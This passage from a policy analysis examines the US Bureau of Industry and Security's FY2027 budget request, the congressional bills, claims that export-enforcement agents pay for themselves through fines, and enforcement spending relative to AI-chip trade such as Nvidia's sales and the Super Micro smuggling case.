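| Staff for leads and prosecutions, and other enforcement costs | 57 | about 27 | – |
| Engineers and technical experts | 38 | 11.7 | $308,000 |
| Section 232 staff | 40 | 19.8 | $495,000 |
| Other Export Administration costs | – | about 4.5 | – |
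| Total | 448 | 215 | $480,000 |

Export Enforcement would receive 83 per cent of the increase. Its budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The administration wanted to give it more than three times the $91 million it spent in 2025. In its submission, quoted by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS called the plan "a structural overhaul" that would let agents act before smuggling networks had done lasting damage.

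Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, gave a lower figure for enforcement, writing that about $255 million of the $450 million was for "export enforcement operations", but did not explain the number. The better figure to use is $301 million, which the appendix and Kessler's testimony both give for the whole unit. The lower figure may cover only the office that employs the agents and leave out the analysts and antiboycott staff, who would then account for the other $46 million, but this is a guess.

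The 38 engineers amount to one for every 7.6 new agents, compared with one for every ten in the 2026 request. In mid-2025 there was one engineer for every 4.5 agents, so agents would still have less technical help than they did then.

BIS may also have gained few engineers in 2026. If it has 629 positions and 299 of them are in enforcement, the other two units have 330 between them, eight fewer than in 2024. The 2026 appropriation therefore probably paid for few of the 19 specialists BIS had wanted, unless BIS cut other jobs to hire them.

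About 9 per cent of the proposed increase, or $20 million, would go to Section 232 tariff work, which covers imports, not exports. BIS had opened a record 12 investigations into imports since January 2025, according to Sheppard Mullin, and the president had imposed tariffs on goods from steel to medicines. These tariffs create continuing work, because companies can ask BIS to add products to the tariff lists or take them off. The 2026 request had included no new staff for this. Kessler argued that the tariffs had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so the extra money for the people who run the programme was well worth it.

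### Why the new positions cost more than the old ones

A new enforcement position would cost $484,000 on average, 19 per cent more than the current average of $408,000. The appendix's breakdown of the whole bureau's spending by type helps to explain the difference.

| Type of spending | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Increase ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 133 | 234 | 101 |
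| Goods and services from other federal bodies | 52 | 107 | 55 |
| Outside contractors and advisers | 30 | 63 | 33 |
| Travel | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Rent, equipment and other costs | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| Total | 235 | 450 | 215 |

Less than half of the increase would go to pay and benefits. The administration budgeted about $239,000 in pay and benefits for each extra year of full-time work, which is realistic. Agent jobs advertised in Salt Lake City pay roughly $137,000 to $178,000, and benefits at the bureau's planned rate would bring the cost per agent to between $190,000 and $247,000.

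The $55 million for other federal bodies is harder to account for. It probably includes background investigations, support from American embassies and services that BIS buys from the Commerce Department, such as legal advice and computing. But the department's Working Capital Fund, which provides the Commerce services, is expected to collect only $42 million more from all its customers. Other purchases must therefore make up at least $13 million of the total, and probably much more.

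Overseas posts could explain most of the extra cost per job. If each of the 40 new overseas officers costs $1 million a year, as the House committee's earlier allowance for Taiwan and Finland suggests, they would account for $40 million of the $151.9 million. If BIS counts all 40 among its 290 new agents, the other 273 agents and support staff would cost about $410,000 each, almost exactly the current average. The fourfold rise in travel spending also fits with posting many more people overseas.

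Some of these costs, such as cars and equipment, would fall after the first year, but the salaries would not. If Congress approved $450 million once and then returned to a lower figure, BIS would have to find savings elsewhere or cut the jobs it had just filled.

### A hiring plan that has already slipped

The appendix also shows that BIS used 497 full-time equivalents (FTE) in 2025, fewer than the number of funded jobs suggests. At the end of fiscal 2024 it had filled 533 of its 585 positions, so its workforce probably shrank by about 7 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that departures in 2025 affected the bureau, but it does not show how many of those who left were agents.

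A shortage of money is only part of the explanation. In 2025 Commerce moved $19 million to BIS from another account, replacing almost all of the $20 million that the White House had withheld. BIS therefore had $190 million in new money that year, not $171 million, and its 2026 appropriation raised its funding by 24 per cent, not 37 per cent. The transfer may have come too late for BIS to use it for hiring.

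The White House estimated 629 FTE for 2026, but the true number is almost certainly lower. The estimate equals the implied number of positions, so it could be right only if BIS had every job filled for the entire year, including the 52 enforcement jobs that Congress funded in late January.

The estimate for 2027 is 1,051 years of work, 422 more than for 2026. To get the extra 422 years from 448 new positions, BIS would need the average recruit to start around 22 October 2026, but by then it had no money for any of them. If the larger budget arrived on 1 April 2027 and every recruit started that day, they could provide only about 224 years of work by the end of September.

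Sheppard Mullin wrote in June that the agents BIS hired in 2026 were "already working cases". These were probably recruits who already had a clearance and training. BIS would have to take on 290 more agents while still training the rest of the previous group.

### Why BIS nearly doubled in a shrinking department

The White House's *Department of Commerce*, the summary chapter in the main budget volume, proposed cutting the whole department's budget by 12.2 per cent. James put the cut at 12.4 per cent, but his 2027 total includes $600 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the administration wanted to move from the Labor Department. Excluding that money, the existing department would be cut by almost 18 per cent on his figures. The administration proposed closing the Economic Development Administration and cutting grants for weather and climate work. BIS, the census and a new office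 to speed up large investments would all grow.

The House Appropriations Committee reduced the proposed cuts but kept the increase for BIS. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the department $10.15 billion, 8.8 per cent less than in 2026.

| Part of the Commerce Department | Change from 2026 in the House bill ($ million) |
|---|---|
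| Bureau of Industry and Security | +215 |
| Economic and Statistical Analysis | +1.5 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | −547 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | −320 |
| Economic Development Administration | −143.5 |
| International Trade Administration | −142 |
| Minority Business Development Agency | −36.5 |
| Telecommunications agency and departmental management | −9 |

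BIS would thus receive almost all of the department's new money, while other parts of the department lost about $1.2 billion. The Republican majority said the increase would "fully support President Trump's export control strategy", and listed it alongside spending on federal police and border protection. The same bill gave the FBI 7.3 per cent more and the Drug Enforcement Administration 9.4 per cent more. The majority grouped BIS with law enforcement agencies, although its department mostly promotes business and research.

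The split between defence and other spending probably helped as well. The House committee had $7.2 billion for defence in this bill, about $1 billion more than in its 2026 bill, and $70.1 billion for everything else, about $500 million less. The administration had wanted to class 79 per cent of the BIS budget as defence-related in 2026. If the share is similar for 2027, most of the bureau's increase would come from the growing defence money, and BIS would hardly have to compete for it with the weather service or the standards institute.

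The narrow vote is poor evidence of opposition to the bureau, because the committee voted on the whole bill, which also cut science funding by 5 per cent and contained disputed provisions on guns and abortion.

### The case that supporters made

On 22 April, with the request before Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, some of them about advanced chips. Lutnick appeared before Senate appropriators the same day and House appropriators the next. According to Roll Call, he called BIS the country's "key defense" against Chinese efforts to get its best chips, and said new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost.

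Also on 22 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the four leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees, urging them to fund the request in full. Brad Carson, the group's president, was the only signatory. He argued that smugglers had taken billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China through shell companies, and that stopping them required more officers on the ground. He also wrote that enforcement protects the much larger sums that American companies and taxpayers invest in AI.

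The smuggling argument is stronger than the argument about protecting investment, which is too general to help Congress choose between $300 million and $450 million. The diversion alleged in the Super Micro indictment alone was worth more than five times the proposed BIS budget, though it has not been proven in court.

Carson also wanted BIS to modernise its technology, but none of the increases BIS itemised was for computer systems. A separate Commerce fund has been paying for the bureau's computer modernisation, along with other projects across the department. The fund's commitments were expected to fall from $54 million in 2026 to $1 million in 2027.

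Changes to the rules could add to the agents' work. In September 2025 BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on Entity List companies to their affiliates, and later suspended it until 9 November 2026. Torres thought the extra enforcement staff would be critical once the rule took effect, because it brings many more foreign buyers under the controls. Peters has also asked Congress to give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case, which would let agents pursue older violations they now have to drop.

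At the same time, the administration was relaxing some of the controls it wanted more agents to enforce. It had opened the way for Nvidia to sell certain advanced chips to China, including the H200, although Lutnick told senators that the company had not yet sold any there. Legal sales could reduce the demand for smuggled chips. But the most powerful chips still could not be sold to China, and BIS would also have to check that buyers of the permitted chips kept to the terms of their licences.

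Critics mostly objected to the request's balance. Sheppard Mullin complained that it offered exporters no faster licences and no better guidance. A more basic weakness was that the bureau had no current staffing plan. This mattered more for 2027 than for 2026 because the administration wanted 370 new enforcement positions, up from 226.

### The Senate bill

The Senate's position changed much more than the House's. For 2026, the Senate committee proposed increasing BIS's funding by $20 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft dated 12 November, would increase it by $179.2 million, or 76 per cent.

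The administration had asked for $179 million more for Export Enforcement and about $36 million more for Export Administration. The Senate figure matches the first amount and leaves out the second. The senators probably accepted the whole enforcement request and rejected the rest, which would mean no money for the 38 engineers or the 40 Section 232 staff. The bill sets only a total for BIS, so a final agreement could divide the money differently. If the senators do intend this split, BIS would get hundreds of new investigators without the specialists they need to establish that a chip or machine required a licence.

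The Senate Appropriations Committee's published reasons do not explain why it changed its position. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a careful balance between competing priorities and limited resources, much as the committee did when it gave BIS $20 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* adds only that the money would protect valuable technology from foreign adversaries. The Super Micro indictment and several large settlements with exporters came between the two bills and may have persuaded senators that BIS could use more money well.

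The bureau's paragraph in the Senate bill does not require it to hire a set number of agents or meet any target. In the explanatory statement, however, the committee instructs agencies in general to spend less on overheads, including rent and non-essential travel. The bill also requires them to report at once when a programme's costs overrun by more than 10 per cent. BIS would be opening offices and sending people abroad under these instructions, and would have to show that the travel was essential.

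The two chambers also disagree about how long BIS may keep the money. The House bill lets BIS keep $180 million until it is spent, and the other $270 million would lapse on 30 September 2027. The Senate bill provides less in total, but $320 million of it would lapse on that date. BIS could keep only the remaining $94 million until it is spent, the same amount as in 2026.

### The deadline of 11 December

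If Congress extends the continuing resolution to 31 March, as the White House has suggested, BIS will have received about $117 million by then. If it uses the expiring money first, it would have to commit another $203 million in the following six months under the Senate bill to avoid losing any, or $153 million under the House bill. Six months at the 2026 rate is about $117 million, so the House version is manageable, but the Senate version would be difficult because BIS hires slowly. BIS could spend some of the money on equipment, training and contracts, but the expiry date is a poor reason to buy them early.

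The House and Senate committees' figures for BIS are $36 million apart, compared with $92 million a year earlier. A compromise a quarter of the way from the Senate figure to the House figure, as in 2026, would give BIS about $423 million. Negotiators can go outside that range, and they have a reason to because the Senate bill is about $3.7 billion larger overall, with $158 million more for the International Trade Administration alone, after subtracting the fees it collects. If the final total is close to the House's, they will have to cut something the Senate wanted, and BIS's increase is an obvious candidate because it is the largest in the Commerce Department by percentage.

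BIS would do worse if the negotiations failed. A full-year continuing resolution like the one for 2025 would normally keep its funding at $235 million, and BIS would have to wait for the 2028 budget to add the 370 enforcement jobs. Congress could write an exception for the bureau, and the support from both committees would make that easier to justify.

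## Whether agents pay for themselves through fines

Export Enforcement has probably brought in more money than it has cost since 2012, but most of that money came from one Chinese company, ZTE. Known penalties per agent are well short of the $3.3 million a year that BIS credits to each one. Even an accurate average would not show what the 290 agents requested for 2027 would bring in.

### The claim

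According to Roll Call, Lutnick told House appropriators on 23 April 2026 that agents stop companies from breaking the rules, "but then we fine these companies and make way, way more revenue". Sheppard Mullin quotes him as telling Congress that agents bring in "between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually".

In his prepared remarks for that day, Lutnick justified the increase by the need to protect American technology and did not mention fines. When he defended the previous year's request in the Senate, he cited convictions, arrests, detentions and seized goods, according to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*.

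In its 2026 submission, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that each special agent had generated an average of over $3.3 million in penalties a year since 2012. A new enforcement position costs about $484,000 a year, so an agent who matched that average would bring in almost seven times what the position costs.

### Where the money goes

BIS cannot spend the penalties it imposes. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, a federal agency must deposit the money it receives in the Treasury unless another law lets the agency keep it, and the bureau's appropriation makes no exception for penalties.

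Civil penalties normally go into the Treasury's general fund. Most criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for victim compensation and support services. Forfeited assets usually go to funds that the Justice and Treasury Departments use for law enforcement, and restitution goes to the victims of the particular crime.

Lutnick spoke of revenue for the United States, not for BIS, so none of this refutes him. But the subcommittee he was addressing would still have to fit the agents' full cost within its spending limit, however much revenue they later brought in.

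### Testing the $3.3 million

BIS did not publish its calculation. If it had 120 to 150 agents over the twelve years, the average implies total penalties of $4.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The submission names only two large penalties, $1.19 billion for ZTE and $300 million for the disk drive maker Seagate, which together make up less than a third of that total. The table adds other large cases that BIS took part in during the period.

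| Company | Date | Announced ($ million) | Payable without further conditions ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford | November 2013 | 100 | 100 |
| Schlumberger | March 2015 | 233 | 233 |
| ZTE, first settlement | March 2017 | 1,190 | 892 |
| ZTE, second settlement | June 2018 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Seagate | April 2023 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | | 3,223 | 2,525 |

The last column leaves out suspended penalties, which a company pays only if it breaks the terms of its settlement.

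ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, admitted shipping American technology to Iran without licences and misleading investigators. BIS's submission dates the $1.19 billion penalty to March 2018, but the company agreed to it a year earlier. The sum included about $430 million for the Justice Department and $101 million for the Treasury's sanctions office. In 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, which led to the second settlement. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect Dramatic Increase in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025), Seagate was penalised for breaking a rule that restricts the sale to Huawei of some foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

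At the fiscal 2024 rate, smaller cases would add about $140 million over twelve years. That would bring the announced total to almost $3.4 billion, or $1.9 million to $2.3 million per agent per year. BIS may have counted forfeitures, or penalties from joint cases that are missing from the table. It may also have divided by fewer agents, since these penalties would average $3.3 million per agent per year for a force of about 85.

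ZTE accounts for 80 per cent of the total in the table. Without it, the average falls to between $430,000 and $540,000 per agent, roughly what a new position costs.

### From $16 million to $324 million

BIS reported that in fiscal 2024, then its latest complete year, it imposed just over $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines. These figures come from the same list of accomplishments as the $3.3 million average. The penalties and fines together amount to about $77,000 for each of 150 agents, or a sixth of the cost of a new position.

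The next year was very different. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report gave figures for both fiscal and calendar years, which should not be mixed.

| Period | Civil penalties ($ million) | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 6.5 | about 23 | about 30 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 108.1 | 170.8 | 278.8 |
| Calendar 2024 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
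| Calendar 2025 | 108 | 216 | 324 |

BIS usually cites the calendar-year figures, which it describes as an 18-fold increase. By fiscal year, total fines rose about ninefold. Both comparisons start from a year when fines were unusually low. According to a summary by Newsroom America, a news aggregator, a CSIS analysis from autumn 2026 found that export control fines were three times recent averages.

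Most of the increase came from Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips. In a July 2025 settlement, BIS alleged that Cadence had supplied $45.3 million of hardware, software and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology, an Entity List party that was using an alias. BIS imposed a $95.3 million civil penalty but suspended half of it until the company paid its criminal penalty to the Justice Department. A court set the criminal fine at $78.5 million in August.

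The two Cadence penalties made up 91 per cent of the $192 million in civil penalties and criminal fines for fiscal 2025. The other cases brought in $18 million, or about $122,000 per agent. Forfeitures were also concentrated, with $70.2 million of the $81.5 million coming from one defendant in a helicopter fraud case.

In February 2026, BIS reached another large settlement, fining Applied Materials $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Peters called it the bureau's second-largest "stand-alone" penalty ever, meaning one that BIS imposed by itself. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. According to Sheppard Mullin, BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, so all the other cases in that period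 came to about $6 million.

In July 2026 Kessler told Congress about a $36 million settlement in a case involving Bosch, the German engineering company. The case concerned the diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a company on the Entity List. BIS probably reached the settlement after mid-April, since Sheppard Mullin's total could not have included the $36 million. Kessler did not say whether any of the sum was suspended or owed to another agency.

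### The best case for the claim

Peters made the most careful version of the argument in February 2026. Export Enforcement received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, plus the forfeitures and about $5 million in restitution. The total was 3.2 times the unit's funding, at the bottom of Lutnick's range.

The longer record also supports him. Penalties averaged about $220 million a year, counting only the sums payable in the table of large cases and adding the penalties from smaller cases. Export Enforcement's budget was $69 million in 2021 and $86 million in 2024.

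Excluding ZTE shows how much the result depends on one company, but ignoring the case altogether would be unfair, because finding a few very large violations is part of the unit's job. The unit has kept finding them. The Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials penalties each exceeded the unit's funding for the year in which BIS announced them.

These comparisons credit BIS with all the money from cases that other agencies also worked on and with money the Treasury cannot use to pay for agents. A stricter test counts only civil penalties that reach the general fund. Civil penalties in fiscal 2025 totaled $108.1 million, all from ten companies, and BIS suspended about $49 million of that. If the companies meet the conditions of the suspensions, the general fund will receive about $59 million, which is less than the unit's cost that year.

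### What one more agent would bring in

The next 290 agents may not bring in three times their cost in penalties, even if the existing agents do. The average is all past penalties divided by the number of agents, but Congress needs to know how much penalties would rise if it paid for more agents.

Fines are only loosely connected to the number of agents, as 2025 showed. Civil penalties and criminal fines rose almost seventeenfold between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while the number of agents probably hardly changed and the bureau's total workforce shrank. The timing of the Cadence settlement explains most of the rise. The new administration's policy may also have contributed, since Lutnick had promised a "dramatic increase in enforcement" in March 2025.

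New agents would probably bring in less in fines than the average agent does. Peters said BIS had adapted to its limited resources by concentrating on the areas most likely to deter violations. If it already gives priority to the most serious cases, new agents will often work on cases it had put aside. Large settlements also require engineers, the department's lawyers and sometimes federal prosecutors, and hiring agents does not increase their number.

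According to Mondaq, BIS argues that heavy caseloads reduce the fines it collects, and it expects the 2027 increase to bring more severe penalties. Dunlap, the former head of the Los Angeles office, told Export Compliance Daily that more money would let the bureau investigate faster. If the backlog contains another case the size of Applied Materials, a few extra agents could pay for themselves many times over, though BIS would have collected some of the extra money later anyway.

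The agents, overseas officers and support staff in the 2027 request would cost $151.9 million a year. One extra case the size of Applied Materials' every 20 months is conceivable and would cover that. Covering it with more ordinary cases would take about 107 extra a year, since the nine civil fines other than Cadence's in fiscal 2025 averaged $1.4 million. That would be a huge increase for a bureau that imposed ten civil fines that year.

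Lutnick's range looks even less likely for the whole enlarged unit. Three times the proposed enforcement budget of $301 million would be about $900 million a year, and the large cases in the table reached that level only in the two ZTE years. Any extra revenue would also arrive late, because few of the new agents would finish training before 2028 and large cases can take years.

### Why fines are a poor measure of deterrence

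Successful enforcement can reduce fines by deterring violations. Suppose 100 companies each make one illegal shipment a year, BIS catches one in ten, and the average fine is $1 million, so fines total $10 million a year. If more agents allow BIS to catch one in five, and half the companies stop breaking the law as a result, it catches ten of the remaining 50 shipments and fines again total $10 million. Illegal shipments have halved, but the new agents have brought in no additional fines.

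Fines also do not correspond to the harm done. In fiscal 2025 BIS fined Haas Automation $1.5 million over machine parts worth $29,254 that went to Entity List parties in Russia and China. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a Chinese company on the list. Another company paid $374,474 for taking a long-range business jet to Russia, although such aircraft cost tens of millions of dollars. These differences can have good reasons, such as whether a company reported itself, but they make total fines a poor guide to what enforcement prevented.

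Much of the agents' work brings in no money. Of the 63 convicted defendants whom BIS named for fiscal 2025, 47 received no fine. One of those 47 got eight years in prison for sending firearms and ammunition to North Korea. In fiscal 2024, when fines were low, BIS detained more than 700 shipments worth over $313 million. An export ban can also hurt a company far more than a fine. When BIS cut ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, the company halted its main operations within weeks.

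Fines matter to companies that would otherwise treat export controls as an ordinary expense, as Kessler said too many businesses did before 2025. Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum civil penalty, which is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The comparable limit for arms exports is about $1.2 million per violation. A higher maximum could strengthen deterrence and would probably increase revenue per agent even if BIS hired no more agents.

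If Congress judged agents by the fines they brought in, agents would have a reason to pursue large American companies, which keep good records and can pay. A smuggler's front company may have no assets left by the time an agent finds it. The three men charged with diverting Super Micro servers to China face prison if convicted, but the case might bring in little money compared with the $2.5 billion of equipment involved.

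Fines can also rise because companies understand the rules less well. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties have gone up while government training and outreach have slowed. If exporters make more mistakes because they get less training and outreach, BIS could collect more in fines while controlling exports less effectively.

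## Enforcement spending compared with the value of controlled semiconductor trade

In fiscal 2026 Export Enforcement had about 37 cents for every $1,000 of data centre equipment that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold worldwide, down from 52 cents the year before. Its funding was much larger relative to goods exported from the United States under a BIS licence, at about $10 per $1,000 in fiscal 2023. AI chip sales have outgrown the enforcement budget, but these ratios don't show how much BIS should spend.

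### The money and the trade

The ratio is a year's enforcement spending divided by the value of the trade, multiplied by 1,000. An agency that spends $100 million policing $50 billion of trade spends $2 per $1,000 of trade. Choosing which spending and trade figures to use is the hard part.

The Export Enforcement budget, which was $86 million in fiscal 2024 and $122 million in fiscal 2026, is a better measure of enforcement spending than the whole BIS budget, which was $191 million and $235 million in those years. The whole budget includes the engineers and licensing officers who help investigators, but it also pays for tariff investigations and the supply chain office.

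Both budgets cover more than chips, and the budget tables divide the money by unit, not by product, so both figures overstate what BIS spends on policing chips. They also leave out spending by other agencies. In fiscal 2023, 57 per cent of BIS licensing officers' rulings on whether a transaction under investigation had needed a licence were for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. Much of the federal work on illegal exports therefore appears in other budgets.

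The value of the trade is harder to settle. The table gives the main candidates.

| Measure | Value ($ billion) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 220.5 | Fiscal 2023 |
| Exports under a BIS licence | 8.5 | Fiscal 2023 |
| Exports under a licence exception | 18.2 | Fiscal 2023 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales worldwide | 334.1 | Year to 25 October 2026 |
| Nvidia's sales to customers based outside the United States | 66.3 | Year to 25 January 2026 |
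| Nvidia's sales to customers based in China | 19.7 | Year to 25 January 2026 |
| Servers in the Super Micro indictment | 2.5 | Not an annual figure |

A licence exception is a standing permission to ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, if the exporter meets certain conditions.

### Why licence figures miss most AI chips

Licence applications give the largest but least useful official total. In fiscal 2002, BIS reviewed 10,767 applications worth $16.8 billion. In fiscal 2020, it processed 37,895 worth $173.7 billion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement measures on the rise*. The average value per application rose from $1.6 million to $4.6 million over that period and reached $5.8 million by 2023.

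In fiscal 2020, companies exported $6.35 billion of goods under licence, less than 4 per cent of the value of that year's applications. Companies export less than they apply for because BIS denies or returns some applications, licences usually last for several years, and companies often ask for more than they end up selling. Some licences also cover foreign-made goods shipped between foreign countries, which do not count as American exports.

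A rule change can also quickly raise the total value of licence applications. In 2020 BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made goods bound for Huawei, including mass-market consumer products. The value of applications then "increased exponentially", according to bureau comments reported by Export Compliance Daily. From 2018 to 2023 BIS approved 2,641 licences worth about $335 billion for Chinese companies on the Entity List, and denied, revoked or returned applications worth another $545 billion. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a year in which China accounted for almost 12 per cent of applications but almost 61 per cent of their value. The average application for China was therefore worth about $44 million that year, compared with about $4 million for the rest of the world.

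The value of exports shipped under licence is a more reliable measure, because BIS takes it from Census Bureau records of actual shipments. It rose to $7.4 billion in fiscal 2021, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement measures see big jump* reports, and to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2023. Licensed exports were about 0.4 per cent of all American exports in both years. The main text of the bureau's report for fiscal 2025 does not give a total for licensed exports.

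The $8.5 billion of licensed exports probably includes few AI chips. In fiscal 2023 American companies exported more than $8.0 billion of military equipment under BIS jurisdiction, $1.1 billion of spacecraft and related items, and $1.2 billion of firearms. BIS reports that 45.6, 40.6 and 64.0 per cent of these, respectively, were exported under licence. If those are shares of value, the three groups account for about $4.9 billion of the licensed total, leaving $3.6 billion for everything else, including chemicals and chips. In roughly the same year, Nvidia alone sold $12.3 billion of products to customers based in China.

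The gap exists mainly because the Census Bureau counts only goods that leave the United States, while factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips and many of them reach buyers without entering the country. BIS still controls these chips under its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology.

Trade statistics from the Census Bureau or the International Trade Commission do not show the value of controlled semiconductor trade. They sort goods by tariff code, which depends on the type of product, such as a processor or a server, while export controls on chips depend largely on performance. One code can contain both a restricted AI chip and an uncontrolled one, so a total for the relevant codes would include much uncontrolled trade and miss the shipments from Taiwan.

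Congress may soon have better figures than the public, because a 2025 law requires BIS to send it an annual report on certain licence applications for buyers in countries under an American arms embargo. It lists the buyer, the item, the value of the sale and the decision for each application. The report is exempt from public disclosure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025).

### What Nvidia's accounts add

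Chipmakers' accounts include sales of goods wherever they are made. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists data centre revenue of $47.5 billion in the year to January 2024, $115.2 billion the next year and $193.7 billion the year after.

Nvidia's financial year ends in January, but its quarters can be regrouped to match the government's fiscal year almost exactly. Its data centre revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter to January 2026 (Nvidia (2026)), then $75.2 billion, $89.0 billion and, in the quarter to 25 October, $107.6 billion. The total, $334.1 billion, was double the roughly $167.0 billion of the previous twelve months.

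This total overstates controlled trade in some ways and understates it in others. It includes networking equipment, which made up 16 per cent of data centre revenue in the year to January 2026, and, more importantly, chips that never leave the United States. American companies accounted for 69 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year, which leaves $66.3 billion from customers based elsewhere. The total omits AMD and other chip designers, as well as the value that server makers add.

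Subtracting sales to American customers does not give a reliable export figure either. In late 2025 Nvidia switched from reporting revenue by shipping destination to reporting it by the location of the customer's headquarters (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). An American cloud company may install its chips in Malaysia, and a Taiwanese server maker may send its chips to Texas. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24 per cent could be worth as much as $10 billion.

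Diverted chips would not stand out in these accounts either, because a server that reaches China through a front company looks like an ordinary sale to a buyer in another country.

### Licences for AI chips to China in 2025 and 2026

Chinese demand for AI chips is large, but very little of it now passes through the licensing system. In the year that BIS restricted the H20, Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion, and their share of its total revenue fell from 19 per cent to 9 per cent. These figures cover all Nvidia products, including gaming chips.

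BIS also became much stricter with companies on the Entity List. It says it granted them 16 new licences between April and December 2025, only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries, and that the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100.

The bureau loosened its policy on chips in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Under the new policy, the buyer must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also list remote users who are based in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia or one of six other countries.

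Few sales followed, if any. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the US government had approved small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers but the company had earned nothing from them, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*. She did not know whether China would let the chips in. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 still assumes no revenue from data centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

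If these sales begin, they could distort the ratio for licensed trade. The chips must pass through the United States for laboratory tests, so the Census Bureau would count them. If Chinese companies bought $10 billion of H200s a year, licensed exports would rise from $8.5 billion to $18.5 billion, and the 2023 enforcement budget would equal $4.64 per $1,000 of those exports instead of $10.09. Enforcement would look less than half as well funded, even though BIS would be checking the added trade unusually closely.

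### The ratios

The next table shows how many dollars BIS had for each $1,000 of trade. For Nvidia's sales outside the United States, it pairs each federal fiscal year with the Nvidia fiscal year that ended four months later.

| Measure of trade | Fiscal year | Export Enforcement | Whole BIS budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 2023 | $0.39 | $0.87 |
| Exports under licence | 2021 | $9.32 | $17.97 |
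| Exports under licence | 2023 | $10.09 | $22.47 |
| Exports under licence or exception | 2021 | $3.05 | $5.88 |
| Exports under licence or exception | 2023 | $3.21 | $7.15 |
| Nvidia's sales to customers based outside the US | 2024 | $1.62 | $3.60 |
| Nvidia's sales to customers based outside the US | 2025 | $1.31 | $2.88 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales worldwide | 2025 | $0.52 | $1.14 |
| Nvidia's data centre sales worldwide | 2026 | $0.37 | $0.70 |

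In 2023 the BIS enforcement budget equalled 39 cents per $1,000 of goods that companies asked to ship, or $10.09 per $1,000 of goods that they shipped under licence. Both figures are correct, so an advocate could cite the first to argue that BIS was badly underfunded or the second to argue that it was comfortably funded.

Enforcement funding grew slightly faster than licensed exports between 2021 and 2023. Congress increased it by 40 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but it still fell by 30 per cent relative to Nvidia's data centre sales. The comparison with Nvidia's sales is more relevant to AI chips, because licensed exports include few of them.

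The 2027 request would reverse the fall, at least briefly. A budget of $301 million would equal 90 cents per $1,000 of Nvidia's sales if those sales stayed at $334.1 billion, or 70 cents if they continued at the latest quarter's rate of about $430 billion a year.

### The server case and other suspected diversion

Enforcement is meant to stop chips from being diverted, so the value of diverted chips is the most relevant measure. It is also the least certain, because smugglers do not report their sales.

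The largest specific figure comes from the Super Micro case, *United States v. Liaw*, in which prosecutors accuse three men of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through South-East Asia. The bureau calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and was an executive and board member there. Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

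The $2.5 billion is more than 20 times the Export Enforcement budget for 2026 and about eight times the amount requested for 2027. The 2026 budget equals $48.80 for every $1,000 of servers in the indictment. That is far more than 37 cents, but it compares the budget with a single alleged scheme, and the same budget has to cover every other case. The $2.5 billion is the prosecutors' figure for one conspiracy, not an annual rate of smuggling, and it includes the price of whole servers, not only their chips.

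The alleged scheme was worth about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's data centre sales in fiscal 2025. Even with such a small share of the market, one well-organised group might move billions of dollars of equipment past a small agency.

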